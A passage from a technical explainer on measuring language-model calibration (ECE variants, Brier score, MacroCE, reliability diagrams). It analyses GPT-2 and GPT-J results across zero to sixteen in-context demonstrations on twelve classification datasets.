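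The most common choice is 15 bins of equal width. Zhao, Sakai and Inoue used ten, from 0 to 1, with the calibration-error function in the TorchMetrics library, and Zhang and colleagues also used ten. Rescaled confidence on a two-label task can't fall below 0.5, so only five of ten equal-width bins can hold predictions, compared with eight on a four-label task. The effective number of bins therefore varies by dataset, and the floor changes with it.

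Equal-count bins put the same number of predictions in each bin. If 400 of 512 confidences lie above 0.9, ten equal-width bins put all 400 in one bin, while ten equal-count bins divide them among about eight. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins gave less biased estimates, and Nixon and colleagues found that they ranked correction methods more consistently. However, the bin edges move when the confidences change, so the third bin may cover different ranges at k = 1 and k = 8. Equal-count bins are probably better for computing ECE, and equal-width bins for comparing a particular range of confidence across k.

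Two refinements reduce the bias further. A debiased estimator subtracts an estimate of the noise in each bin. The sweep method of Roelofs and colleagues increases the number of equal-count bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. Debiasing did better for perfectly calibrated models and the sweep for miscalibrated ones. The choice of measure can affect which correction method is selected. Roelofs and colleagues used each measure to choose among three correction methods for ten image classifiers. Standard ECE led to the same choice as a more careful estimate for three of the classifiers, and the sweep did so for seven.

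### Measures without bins

No measure can be accurate for every possible model. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) adapts a proof that any estimator of squared calibration error will be badly wrong on average for some pattern of errors, however large the sample. Accuracy could in principle jump up and down between neighbouring confidences in a pattern that no finite sample would reveal. Every practical measure therefore assumes that predictions with similar confidences have similar accuracy.

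**Neighbouring predictions.** Chatterjee and Barber's measure, rankECE, applies this assumption directly. It sorts the predictions by confidence, computes each one's error (1 if right or 0 if wrong, minus the confidence), multiplies it by the next one's error, and averages the products. For a calibrated model, the errors are independent noise around zero, so the products average zero. If the model is overconfident by 0.2 in some range, neighbouring errors there both average −0.2, and their product averages +0.04, the square of the gap. The measure has no bins to choose, and its expected value never exceeds the true squared calibration error.

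One comparison of rankECE with binned squared error used four pretrained sentiment classifiers and samples of 100 to 10,000 Amazon and Yelp reviews. On the Amazon reviews, ten bins worked well for two classifiers but not for the two trained on SST-2, and letting the number of bins grow in proportion to the sample size left a lasting upward bias. rankECE was closer to the reference value for all four. For in-context learning, rankECE should use only one try per query. Two tries on the same query often have similar confidences and the same outcome, so they would tend to rank next to each other and produce a positive product even for a calibrated model.

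**Smooth calibration error.** The exact, unbinned ECE can jump after a tiny change in the model's confidences. The earlier model that always reports 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is 0. If its confidence rises to 0.701 on the answers it gets right and falls to 0.699 on the ones it gets wrong, its accuracy is 100% at 0.701 and 0% at 0.699, and the exact ECE becomes 0.419.

Smooth calibration error avoids such jumps. It weights the errors by a function of confidence that can't change quickly, and takes the weighting that makes the average error largest. Two predictions at 0.699 and 0.701 must get almost the same weight, so this model's smooth error stays near zero. The measure is tied to the distance from calibration, meaning the average change in confidence needed to reach the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor. *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth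 Calibration Error* (2025) quotes the relation, which Błasiok and colleagues proved:

smooth error ≤ distance ≤ 4 × sqrt(2 × smooth error).

The upper bound is loose. A smooth error of 0.01 allows a distance of up to 0.57.

**Held-out checks.** Berta and colleagues take a third approach with their estimator, also called V-ECE. They divide the test predictions into five parts, fit a correction on four, and use it on the fifth only to decide whether each confidence is too high or too low. If the confidence is judged too high, the prediction's score is its confidence minus its outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it is judged too low, the score is the outcome minus the confidence. Suppose the model reports a confidence of 0.9, its true accuracy is 0.7, and the correction rightly judges the confidence too high. A wrong answer then scores 0.9 and a right one −0.1, so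 the average is 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.20, which is the gap between confidence and accuracy. Misjudging the direction lowers the average, so the estimate is too low on average, whereas binned ECE is usually too high.

Berta and colleagues tested 17 estimators on two-class problems. They used real classifiers' predictions on tabular data but simulated the labels, so they knew the true error. Most of the estimators that fit and measure on the same data overestimated absolute calibration error in 69% to 98% of draws, compared with 13% to 34% for the held-out versions. Ordinary ECE with 15 equal-count bins was still about as accurate as the default version of V-ECE, while ECE with equal-width bins was significantly less accurate. Equal-count ECE, reported alongside its simulated floor, is therefore a reasonable choice for a two-label task. When there were three or more labels and error was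 measured over all of them, V-ECE was clearly the most accurate of the five estimators that could handle the task.

### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Because the score is an average over single predictions, it needs no bins, isn't biased upward in small samples, and works well with the bootstrap.

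Its drawback is that it mixes calibration with other things. If c is the true accuracy at a given confidence,

Brier score = average of (confidence − c)² + average of c(1 − c).

The first term is squared calibration error, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain after a perfect correction. In the first version of the 100-prediction example, the terms are 0.041 and 0.227, for a score of 0.268. The model would get a better score, 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.233, if it reported its overall accuracy of 0.63 as its confidence for every query.

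The second term usually shrinks when accuracy rises. If the Brier score falls from k = 1 to k = 8, the model may be answering more queries correctly, with no improvement in calibration.

Log loss is the average of −ln(probability of the correct label). GPT-2 and GPT-J were trained to minimise this quantity, though here it is applied only to the label words. It splits in the same way as the Brier score but penalises confident mistakes much more. A wrong answer at confidence 0.999 has a Brier score of at most 1 but a two-label log loss of 6.9, and log loss has no upper limit. In the example, treated as a two-label task, the log loss is 0.855, which is worse than the 0.693 for reporting 0.5 every time. The 15 wrong answers at confidence 0.96 account for more than half of it. A few extreme predictions can therefore dominate the comparison between two values of k.

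With more than two labels, both scores can use all the label probabilities or only the confidence in the predicted label. The two options give different numbers, so a report has to state which it uses.

### Error by class, and macro-averaged error

Ordinary ECE uses only the probability of the predicted label. Class-wise error is computed for each label separately. It bins the label's probabilities on all queries, including those where the model chose another label, and compares the probabilities in each bin with how often that label is correct.

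The model in the earlier example, which makes 50 "Positive" and 50 "Negative" predictions at 0.8 and gets 35 and 45 of them right, has an ECE of zero. But 70% of the reviews are positive where it gives "Positive" a probability of 0.8, and only 10% are where it gives 0.2. The class-wise error for "Positive" is therefore 0.10, and by symmetry the same for "Negative". Berta and colleagues add the labels' errors together, which gives 0.20, while others average them. On a task with many labels, most probabilities are close to zero, which lowers the average, so it is useful to report the error for the worst label as well. Each label also has its own floor.

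*Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a different measure with a similar name, macro-averaged calibration error (MacroCE). It is the average of the mean of 1 − confidence over the right answers and the mean confidence over the wrong ones. The paper uses MacroCE because errors within a bin can cancel in ECE. If a bin contains one wrong answer at confidence 1 and one right answer at confidence 0, and there are no other answers, ECE is 0 but MacroCE is 1.

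The definition simplifies to

MacroCE = ½ × (1 − [mean confidence when right − mean confidence when wrong]).

So MacroCE depends only on the difference between the two means. A model that always reports 0.7 has a MacroCE of 0.5 whether it is right 70% of the time or 20%. In the 100-prediction example, the means are 0.835 and 0.781, and MacroCE is 0.473, only slightly better than the 0.5 for a constant confidence. MacroCE is closer to a measure of separation, like AUROC, than to a measure of calibration.

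This helps to explain a result from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, who gave text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, increasing numbers of demonstrations (k) on question-answering tasks. ECE fell but MacroCE did not. The researchers suggest that demonstrations make the model more reliable on questions it can answer, but may raise its confidence without helping on questions it can't. The formula allows a simpler explanation, that average confidence moved closer to accuracy while the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers did not grow.

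The result is only suggestive for GPT-2 and GPT-J because it comes from a different kind of model, which answered questions instead of choosing between fixed labels. The two test sets were also small enough, at 229 and 100 questions, for the floor to matter. Some of the paper's MacroCE values exceed 100%, which is impossible for an average of two errors between 0 and 1. These values appear to be sums of the two errors, which would double the scale without changing the direction of the trend.

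### What to report at each k

Describing accuracy, direction, size and separation takes a short list of numbers. The values below are for the first version of the 100-prediction example.

| Measure | Value | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and mean confidence | 0.63 and 0.815 | Which of the two changed when k changed |
| Signed gap, with a bootstrap interval | +0.185 (0.09 to 0.28) | Direction of the error, with no bins and no floor |
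| ECE and its finite-sample floor | 0.185 and 0.048 | Errors that cancel in the signed gap, and whether chance could explain them |
| Brier score, next to that of a constant confidence | 0.268 and 0.233 | Whether the confidences are of any use as they stand |
| AUROC | 0.59 | Whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones |
| Class-wise error | needs the labels | Opposite errors on different labels |

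Log loss is a useful addition if very confident mistakes would be costly. MacroCE adds little once AUROC and the signed gap are there.

The bins should follow the same rule at every k, and the report should state that rule. Ideally, the report should also come with a file that has one row per prediction, giving the query, k, the demonstration set, the probability of every label word and the correct label, so that readers can recompute every measure in the table with their own bins.

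## Reading reliability diagrams and confidence distributions

A reliability diagram groups predictions into bins by confidence and plots the accuracy of each bin against its confidence. It shows at which confidence levels a model is overconfident or underconfident, which ECE alone does not. It doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, so the reader also needs the confidence distribution, a histogram of the model's confidences.

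### How to draw the two plots

Both plots can use the same bins as ECE. The reliability diagram shows each bin's accuracy as the height of a bar or point. For a perfectly calibrated model, these heights fall on the diagonal, apart from sampling noise. The model is overconfident in bins below the diagonal and underconfident in bins above it. Guo and colleagues put the confidence histogram directly above the diagram, but most later papers left it out, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023).

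Each point should be plotted at the mean confidence in its bin, not at the bin's centre. If GPT-2 gives every answer a confidence of 0.99 and is right 95% of the time, it is overconfident by 4 percentage points. Plotting the point at 0.95, the centre of the last of ten bins, hides this because the point falls exactly on the diagonal. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) puts the largest possible distortion at half the width of a bin, which is 5 percentage points with ten bins.

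Some diagrams for two-label tasks plot the probability of one label, such as "Positive", against how often that label is correct. Confident "Negative" answers are in the left half, and an overconfident model's bars end above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. If a diagram for a two-label task has bars to the left of 0.5, it plots either one label's probability or raw confidence.

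Nakkiran and colleagues draw a smooth curve instead of separate bins and make the line thicker where there are more predictions. They add a cross at the model's mean confidence and overall accuracy, and two overlaid histograms at the bottom, one for correct and one for incorrect predictions. The vertical distance from the cross to the diagonal is the signed gap.

### Why the diagram needs the distribution

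The two models below have identical reliability diagrams. Each makes 500 predictions, but the first is mostly unsure and the second is mostly sure.

| Mean confidence in bin | Accuracy in bin | Predictions, first model | Predictions, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 280 | 20 |
| 0.65 | 0.60 | 100 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 40 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 20 | 280 |
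| **ECE** | | **0.042** | **0.158** |

The second model's ECE is almost four times as high, because most of its predictions are in the bins with the largest gaps. If these were the same model at k = 1 and k = 8, its ECE would have risen sharply even though every bar in the reliability diagram stayed the same height.

For the same reason, the area between the curve and the diagonal is a poor guide to ECE. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) shades this area and describes ECE as a summary of it. The area matches ECE only if the predictions are spread evenly over the confidence range.

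### Bins with few predictions

The last bin has a gap of 0.20 for both models. The first model has 20 predictions in that bin, so its accuracy has a standard error of 0.097 and the gap is about two standard errors. The second model has 280, so the gap is almost eight standard errors. Some papers leave out sparse bins. *CALIBER* (2026), which studies confidence in reasoning models, omits bins with fewer than 10 samples. This limit is lenient, since an accuracy of 0.5 measured on ten predictions still has a standard error of 0.16.

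Error bars are more informative than a cut-off. The simplest show one standard error on each side of the accuracy, as in a 500-prediction example in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). They fail in bins with few predictions, where they are most needed. If a bin holds four predictions and all are right, the estimated standard error is zero, whereas an exact binomial interval, which *Classifier Calibration* also illustrates, would run from 0.40 to 1.

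Another option is to draw consistency bars, which show how far a calibrated model would stray from the diagonal by chance. Bröcker and Smith (2006) introduced them for weather forecasts in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*. The simulation is the same as for the finite-sample floor, except that each run draws its confidences with replacement from the model's own and records the accuracy in each bin instead of the ECE. Each bin's bar then covers a range of these accuracies, such as the 5th to the 95th percentile.

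*Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) uses 1,000 repeats. A single bin outside its bar is weak evidence of miscalibration when the plot has several bins. With five bins and 90% bars, a perfectly calibrated model has about a 41% chance of at least one bin falling outside its bar. The bars are also valid only for independent predictions, so they are too narrow if the plot pools several tries on the same queries.

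The choice of bins can also change the diagram. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 92 rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got very different diagrams. Their alternative determines the bins from the data, by merging neighbouring forecasts until the observed frequency never falls as the forecast rises. It assumes that the true frequency never falls either, which is natural for rain forecasts but less safe for GPT-2. A strong preference for one label could make GPT-2's most confident answers its least accurate, and this method would then draw a flat line where the true curve slopes down.

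### Common patterns

If every bar is below the diagonal, the model is overconfident at every confidence level and its ECE equals its signed gap. Zhang and colleagues found that LLaMA models were consistently overconfident on four reasoning tasks when the prompt contained four demonstrations.

Bars above the diagonal mean underconfidence, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls less common. Readers can sometimes infer underconfidence without a diagram. Confidence can't exceed 1, so overconfident bins can't add more to the ECE than the model's error rate. LLaMA-30B was right 96.4% of the time on SST-2 with four demonstrations, so overconfidence explains at most 3.6 points of its ECE. Zhang and colleagues report that ECE as 11.2% in one table and 31.0% in another, and by either figure the model was mainly underconfident. If these confidences are raw, that could explain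 part of the underconfidence.

The bars can also cross the diagonal. If they are above it at low confidence and below it at high confidence, the confidences are too spread out; if the reverse is true, the confidences are too close together. In both cases the signed gap can be near zero while the ECE is large. A crossing may also come from pooling different tasks. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a model that was underconfident on an easier set of mathematics problems and overconfident on two harder sets. One diagram for all three could show a crossing that none of them has alone, so each dataset needs its own diagram.

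Sometimes nearly all confidences are close to 1. On two of the reasoning tasks of Zhang and colleagues, the 13- and 30-billion-parameter LLaMA models gave nearly all predictions a confidence above 0.8. Only the last two bars of the diagram are then informative, because the others are empty or based on a handful of predictions. Splitting the last bin helps, because it separates confidences such as 0.91 and 0.999, which imply very different error rates.

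At the other extreme, nearly all confidences are close to chance, which is 0.5 on a two-label task and 0.25 on a four-label one. The diagram then has only one or two points. *CALIBER* left one method out of its diagrams because all of that method's confidences fell into one or two bins. Such a model may be well calibrated, but its confidence hardly differs from one answer to the next.

In a flat diagram, accuracy is the same in every bin, so an answer given with confidence 0.95 is no more likely to be right than one given with 0.55. The bars cross the diagonal where confidence equals overall accuracy, and the AUROC is about 0.5. Confidence can be nearly as uninformative when the diagram slopes upward, so Dimitriadis and colleagues print a measure of discrimination on their diagrams. Discrimination is the Brier score of a constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy, minus the Brier score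 the model would have after perfect recalibration. In the table above, accuracy rises from 0.55 to 0.75 across the bins, but discrimination is only 0.003 for both models, compared with constant-confidence scores of 0.24 and 0.21, because most of their predictions lie in one or two bins with similar accuracies.

### Splitting correct and wrong predictions

Two histograms of confidence, one for correct predictions and one for wrong ones, show how well confidence separates the two. If both use counts and the same bins, the reader can also compute the whole reliability diagram from them. For example, the second model in the table has 210 correct and 70 wrong predictions in its last bin, so its accuracy there is 210 / 280 = 0.75. If each histogram instead shows the share of its own group in each bin, the reader also needs the overall accuracy.

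Even a calibrated model gets some confident predictions wrong. Of 280 predictions at a confidence of 0.95, it would get 14 wrong. The second model gets 70 wrong, so it is overconfident at that level. If the two histograms coincide, they show poor separation, which is a separate fault from miscalibration.

Zhang and colleagues count the wrong answers above each confidence threshold for different numbers of demonstrations, k. This is a cumulative version of the second histogram. The count depends on the total number of wrong answers, so it should be divided by that total before it is compared across k.

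### GPT-2 on hate speech

Zhao, Sakai and Inoue's method adds a little random noise to the model's parameters. They illustrate it with GPT-2 on hate_speech18, a four-label dataset of posts from a white supremacist forum. With four demonstrations, GPT-2's ECE was 28.14% without noise and 9.01% with it.

Their figure has three panels, each comparing GPT-2 with and without noise. The left panel combines a reliability diagram with the distribution of all confidences. Wide bars show accuracy, grey bars next to them show ideal accuracy, and narrow bars show the confidence distribution. The accuracy bars are closer to the ideal with noise. The upper right panel shows the confidence distribution for correct predictions, which is further to the right with noise. The lower right panel shows the distribution for wrong predictions, which is further to the left with noise. Zhao, Sakai and Inoue conclude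 that noise reduces overconfidence in wrong predictions and underconfidence in correct ones.

The rise in accuracy, from 43.62% to 67.25%, could account for most or all of the improvement even if the confidences did not change, which would be a less favourable explanation. GPT-2 cannot have been underconfident in every bin before the noise, because its mean confidence would then have been about 15%, and rescaled confidence on four labels is at least 25%. If it was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 72%. If that mean stayed the same while accuracy rose, the signed gap would be only 4.5 points.

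The shifts in the right-hand panels could also arise without any change in the model's confidence on individual queries. Suppose a model gets five answers right, each with confidence 0.6, and five wrong, two with confidence 0.9 and three with 0.5. If the two wrong answers at 0.9 become right and every confidence stays the same, mean confidence rises from 0.60 to 0.69 for right answers and falls from 0.66 to 0.50 for wrong ones, which is the same pattern as in the figure.

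GPT-2 may have become more accurate simply by giving the most common label more often. A classifier that always chose that label would have an accuracy of about 87% and a macro-F1 of about 23%. F1 combines the share of a label's cases that a classifier finds with the share of its predictions of that label that are correct, and macro-F1 averages this over the labels. The noise moved GPT-2 towards both values, with macro-F1 rising from 18.24% to 23.74%. A separate diagram for each predicted label would show whether confidence matched accuracy more closely within a label or whether the mix of predicted labels changed.

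### GPT-2 on film reviews

GPT-2's ECE on SST-2 with four demonstrations was 1.89%, the lowest that Zhao, Sakai and Inoue report for either model at k = 4 without noise. As the previous section explained, chance alone would produce about this much ECE in a perfectly calibrated model. The low ECE is good evidence that GPT-2's mean confidence was close to its accuracy of 59.47%, since the gap between the two can't exceed the ECE, but it isn't evidence that the confidences were useful.

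Two imaginary models can both have 60% accuracy and perfect calibration but differ in how useful their confidence is. The first gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. The second gives three quarters of its answers a confidence of 0.5 and the rest 0.9, and is right on 50% of the first group and 90% of the second. With 512 queries, the models' finite-sample floors are 1.7% and 2.1%, so an ECE of 1.89% is consistent with either. But only the second model's confidence helps a user decide which answers to trust, with an AUROC of 0.66 compared with 0.5 for the first. Their confidence distributions would distinguish them, with one spike for the first model and two for the second.

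Even a classifier that ignored the reviews could match GPT-2's ECE. The more common label covers 55.8% of SST-2, so a classifier that always gave this label with a confidence of 0.558 would have an expected ECE of about 1.8% on 512 queries. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes such a model as having zero calibration loss but also zero refinement, because its predictions never vary. This classifier's accuracy would be less than four points below GPT-2's, which is under two standard errors for a test set of this size.

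However, GPT-2 used both labels and probably learned something about the task, since its macro-F1 was 59.46%, compared with about 36% for the constant classifier.

GPT-J's ECE on the same task was 10.75%, but its accuracy was 79.15%, and its probabilities may well have been better overall than GPT-2's. If each model had given every answer the same confidence, and that confidence had differed from the model's accuracy by 10.75 points for GPT-J and 1.89 points for GPT-2, their Brier scores would be about 0.177 for GPT-J and 0.241 for GPT-2 (lower is better).

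### Comparing diagrams across k

Zhao, Sakai and Inoue published diagrams for GPT-J at all six values of k and for GPT-2 at k = 0, 1, 2 and 4, with the confidence distributions in separate figures. Readers have to pair the two for each dataset. Anyone drawing new ones can make the comparison easier:

1. Fix the queries, the definition of confidence and the bin edges before looking at any results. Give every diagram axes from 0 to 1.
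2. Plot each bin at its mean confidence. Add consistency bars computed from the confidences at that k, and a cross for overall confidence and accuracy.
3. Under each diagram, draw the histograms for correct and wrong predictions on the same vertical scale for every k, with the counts printed.
4. Read the histograms first. If many predictions have moved to other bins, ECE may have changed although the bars did not.
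5. Follow the cross from one k to the next. A move to the right is a rise in confidence, and a move upward is a rise in accuracy.
6. Compare individual bars only where both bins are well filled. An accuracy of 0.70 on 100 predictions and one of 0.60 on another 100 differ by only 1.5 standard errors. The two bins may also hold different queries, so a higher bar doesn't show that the model improved on any particular query.
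7. Check whether the correct and wrong histograms have moved apart, and confirm it with the AUROC.
8. Redraw the diagrams with one bin more and one bin fewer, and separately for each predicted label. Discard any pattern that depends on the number of bins.

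## What was measured in GPT-2 and GPT-J from zero to sixteen demonstrations

With sixteen demonstrations in the prompt, GPT-J was about as badly calibrated on average as with none, but its calibration changed greatly in opposite directions on some tasks. Its ECE fell from 47% with one demonstration to 13% with sixteen on one hate-speech task, and rose from 19% with two demonstrations to 54% with sixteen on a poetry task.

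Zhao, Sakai and Inoue measured both models without noise as a baseline for their noise method. All the results below come from those measurements.

### How the experiments worked

The twelve datasets have between two and four labels:

- **Two labels:** SST-2 (film reviews), RTE (whether one text follows from another), MRPC (paraphrases), and Ethos and tweet_eval_hate (hate speech).
- **Three labels:** financial_phrasebank (sentiment in financial news), tweet_eval_sentiment, and two SemEval datasets about sentiment towards one aspect of a restaurant or a laptop.
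- **Four labels:** hate_speech18 (forum posts), tweet_eval_emotion and poem_sentiment.

Zhao, Sakai and Inoue shuffled each dataset and took the last 512 items as the test set. The demonstrations for each query came from the other 511 test items, so every item served both as a query and as a possible demonstration. They used a minimal template:

```
Input: <text>, Label: <label>
Input: <query>, Label:
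```

For the SemEval tasks, the template adds "Aspect:" and the name of the aspect. For RTE and MRPC, it adds "Text 2:" and the second text. The template never describes the task or lists the labels. At k = 0, an RTE prompt is therefore just two texts followed by the word "Label", and nothing in it indicates that the task is to decide whether one text follows from the other.

The zero-shot results also help show whether the confidences are rescaled over the label words. On SST-2 at k = 0, GPT-J had an accuracy of 66.4% and an ECE of 3.5%, so its mean confidence was between 62.9% and 69.9%. If these were raw probabilities, the label words would have had most of the next-token probability after a prompt that never mentions them. LLaMA-30B's mean confidence at k = 0 was far lower on the three tasks described earlier. GPT-J's confidences are therefore almost certainly rescaled, and the researchers'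 released code could confirm this.

### The averages hide the trends

The table gives mean accuracy and mean ECE on the test sets, in percent. MRPC and Ethos have no results at k = 16, so it also gives GPT-J's means over the other ten datasets.

| | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J accuracy, all available datasets | 45.4 | 53.6 | 52.2 | 52.2 | 50.3 |
| GPT-J ECE, all available datasets | 25.5 | 30.0 | 26.8 | 25.9 | 26.8 |
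| GPT-J accuracy, same ten datasets | 43.1 | 53.9 | 52.4 | 51.8 | 50.3 |
| GPT-J ECE, same ten datasets | 26.8 | 27.2 | 25.7 | 26.3 | 26.8 |
| GPT-2 accuracy, twelve datasets | 37.7 | 44.4 | 45.4 | 44.4 | – |
| GPT-2 ECE, twelve datasets | – | 25.9 | 24.2 | 23.6 | – |

Averaged over all available datasets, GPT-J's ECE seems to peak at one demonstration. Most of this peak comes from MRPC and Ethos, where the first demonstration raised ECE by 26 and 23 points. Averaged over a fixed set of ten datasets, ECE stays between 25.7% and 27.2% for every number of demonstrations in the table.

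The first demonstration raised GPT-J's accuracy on those ten datasets by 10.8 points but did not lower ECE. Further demonstrations lowered accuracy slightly, whereas Dhar and colleagues found that accuracy generally improves with more demonstrations. They also found that calibration error behaves erratically, as it did for GPT-J.

Between k = 0 and k = 16, mean ECE over the ten datasets hardly changed, but ECE on individual datasets changed by 12.7 points on average, rising on five and falling on the other five.

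GPT-2's mean ECE fell by 2.3 points between k = 1 and k = 4. The change varied so much between datasets that this drop is only about one standard error, so it is weak evidence that GPT-2's calibration would also improve on a new task.

### GPT-J on each dataset

Each cell below gives accuracy, then ECE, in percent. The second column gives the share of the most common label in the whole dataset, which is roughly the accuracy of always predicting that label. A dash marks a missing or unreliable value.

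| Dataset | Most common label | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tweet_eval_hate | 58.0 | 46.9 / 36.3 | 50.7 / 47.0 | 51.7 / 36.6 | 53.2 / 24.5 | 54.6 / 16.8 | 55.9 / 13.5 |
| RTE | 50.2 | 49.8 / 31.5 | 50.5 / 49.2 | 48.1 / 41.8 | 46.5 / 32.4 | – | 46.0 / 29.9 |
| Ethos | 56.6 | 54.1 / 24.6 | 50.4 / 47.4 | 51.4 / 36.6 | 57.7 / 19.0 | – | – |
| MRPC | 67.4 | 59.2 / 13.8 | 53.5 / 39.9 | 51.0 / 28.3 | – | 39.4 / 29.8 | – |
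| tweet_eval_sentiment | 45.3 | 49.2 / 22.1 | 44.8 / 27.6 | 48.8 / 19.9 | 50.2 / 16.6 | 50.7 / 14.1 | 51.7 / 11.2 |
| poem_sentiment | 62.2 | 17.4 / 35.3 | 35.1 / 28.2 | 39.2 / 18.6 | 33.1 / 30.3 | 25.7 / 44.9 | 18.8 / 53.7 |
| SemEval laptops | 45.3 | 39.5 / 16.9 | 51.6 / 16.0 | 39.3 / 26.7 | 34.3 / 36.8 | 30.8 / 43.8 | 30.0 / 43.1 |
| SemEval restaurants | 61.2 | 28.9 / 33.4 | 53.7 / 12.1 | 36.7 / 27.9 | 33.7 / 34.5 | 33.3 / 36.2 | 35.0 / 34.1 |
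| financial_phrasebank | 61.4 | 61.9 / 15.1 | 52.3 / 28.2 | 60.8 / 23.0 | 61.9 / 23.7 | 61.8 / 25.0 | 61.8 / 26.9 |
| tweet_eval_emotion | 43.0 | 41.6 / 46.5 | 41.9 / 45.3 | 44.3 / 44.5 | 44.7 / 44.1 | 46.4 / 41.8 | 47.1 / 40.8 |
| hate_speech18 | 86.9 | 29.9 / 26.9 | 84.9 / 14.0 | 82.4 / 13.2 | 81.3 / 9.4 | 77.1 / 7.9 | 75.0 / 4.5 |
| SST-2 | 55.8 | 66.4 / 3.5 | 73.9 / 4.6 | 72.6 / 4.8 | 79.2 / 10.8 | – | 81.9 / 10.0 |

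The published tables don't give mean confidence, but it can be at most accuracy plus ECE. It equals that sum if no bin is underconfident.

On four of the five two-label tasks, GPT-J's ECE was highest with one demonstration (k = 1). Accuracy was close to 50%, while the maximum mean confidence was 93% on MRPC and 98% or more on tweet_eval_hate, Ethos and RTE.

The actual mean confidence was probably close to these maximums. On tweet_eval_hate, rescaled confidence can't be below 50% and accuracy was 50.7%, so GPT-J could have been underconfident overall by at most 0.7 points. A mean confidence far below 98% is still mathematically possible, but it would require some bins where accuracy was well above confidence, balanced by others where accuracy was well below 50%. That would be a strange pattern for a model with no apparent skill at the task.

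As k rose from 1 to 16, GPT-J's ECE on tweet_eval_hate fell by 33.5 points, but its accuracy rose by only 5.2 points. If GPT-J was overconfident throughout, the other 28 points came from a drop in mean confidence, from about 98% to 69%. Accuracy at k = 16 was still below the share of the most common label.

On RTE, GPT-J became better calibrated while its accuracy got worse. Between k = 1 and k = 16, ECE fell from 49.2% to 29.9% and accuracy fell from 50.5% to 46.0%. Macro-F1 fell to 35.6%. A classifier that always gives the same label has a macro-F1 of about 33% on a balanced two-label task, so GPT-J probably gave one label most of the time.

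MRPC followed the same pattern only up to k = 2. By k = 8, accuracy had fallen to 39.4%, and ECE was no lower than at k = 2. The three-label task tweet_eval_sentiment also peaked at one demonstration, but the rise was smaller and the later fall was steady.

Accuracy was highest and ECE lowest at k = 1 on the two SemEval tasks and at k = 2 on poem_sentiment. Adding more demonstrations made both accuracy and calibration worse.

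On SemEval laptops, GPT-J's accuracy fell by 21.6 points between k = 1 and k = 16, while its ECE rose by 27.1 points. If no bin was underconfident, mean confidence rose by 5.5 points, and the drop in accuracy accounts for about four fifths of the increase in ECE.

On SemEval restaurants, most of the decline in accuracy and calibration came with the second demonstration, when accuracy dropped from 53.7% to 36.7% and ECE rose from 12.1% to 27.9%. Both stayed almost level from k = 4 to k = 16.

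On poem_sentiment at k = 16, GPT-J was overconfident overall, with mean confidence at least 16 points above accuracy. Its accuracy was 18.8% and its ECE was 53.7 points. Confidence can't be below zero, so underconfident bins can add at most 18.8 points to the ECE, which leaves at least about 35 for the overconfident bins. Mean confidence exceeds accuracy by the overconfident bins' share minus the underconfident bins' share, which is at least 16 points whether or not the confidences are rescaled.

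With 16 demonstrations, GPT-J's macro-F1 on the poems was 9.6%. A classifier that gave every poem the same label and was right 18.8% of the time would score 7.9%. This suggests that GPT-J gave almost all the poems the same label, and that this label was not the most common one.

On financial_phrasebank, GPT-J's accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of 61.8% from k = 4 onwards, which is almost exactly the share of the most common label. Its macro-F1 at k = 16 was 25.8%, compared with 25.5% for a classifier that always gives that label, so GPT-J had almost stopped distinguishing between the sentences. ECE still rose from 23.7% to 26.9%. Since accuracy barely changed, the rise must come from the confidences, which probably increased.

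On tweet_eval_emotion, accuracy rose by 5.5 points between k = 0 and k = 16, and ECE fell by 5.7. The maximum mean confidence was between 87% and 89% at every k. The simplest explanation is that calibration improved only because GPT-J got more answers right while its mean confidence stayed at about 88%.

**Two tasks where the direction is unclear.** On hate_speech18, accuracy and ECE both fell after the first demonstration. Two opposite explanations fit these figures:

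- If GPT-J was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence fell from 99% at k = 1 to 79% at k = 16.
- If it was underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence stayed between 69% and 72%, and accuracy fell towards it.

The reliability diagrams can distinguish the two.

GPT-J learned most clearly from demonstrations on the SST-2 task, where its accuracy rose from 66.4% to 81.9%. Its calibration did not improve with accuracy. ECE was between 3.5% and 4.8% up to k = 2, close to the finite-sample floor of about 3%, and about 10% at k = 4 and k = 16. It was never above 10.8%. Mean confidence at k = 4 could have been anywhere from 68% to 90%, so GPT-J may have been underconfident because its accuracy rose faster than its confidence, or overconfident because its confidence rose faster.

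### GPT-2 on each dataset

The GPT-2 results stop at k = 4. Each cell again gives accuracy and then ECE.

| Dataset | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.2 / 43.6 | 49.7 / 36.7 | 50.9 / 31.4 |
| financial_phrasebank | 45.1 / 22.1 | 47.4 / 17.4 | 52.3 / 8.0 |
| SemEval laptops | 38.5 / 24.6 | 39.7 / 20.4 | 39.4 / 15.0 |
| poem_sentiment | 35.1 / 18.8 | 38.3 / 12.5 | 39.6 / 9.3 |
| Ethos | 48.7 / 35.2 | 48.3 / 39.9 | 45.9 / 45.2 |
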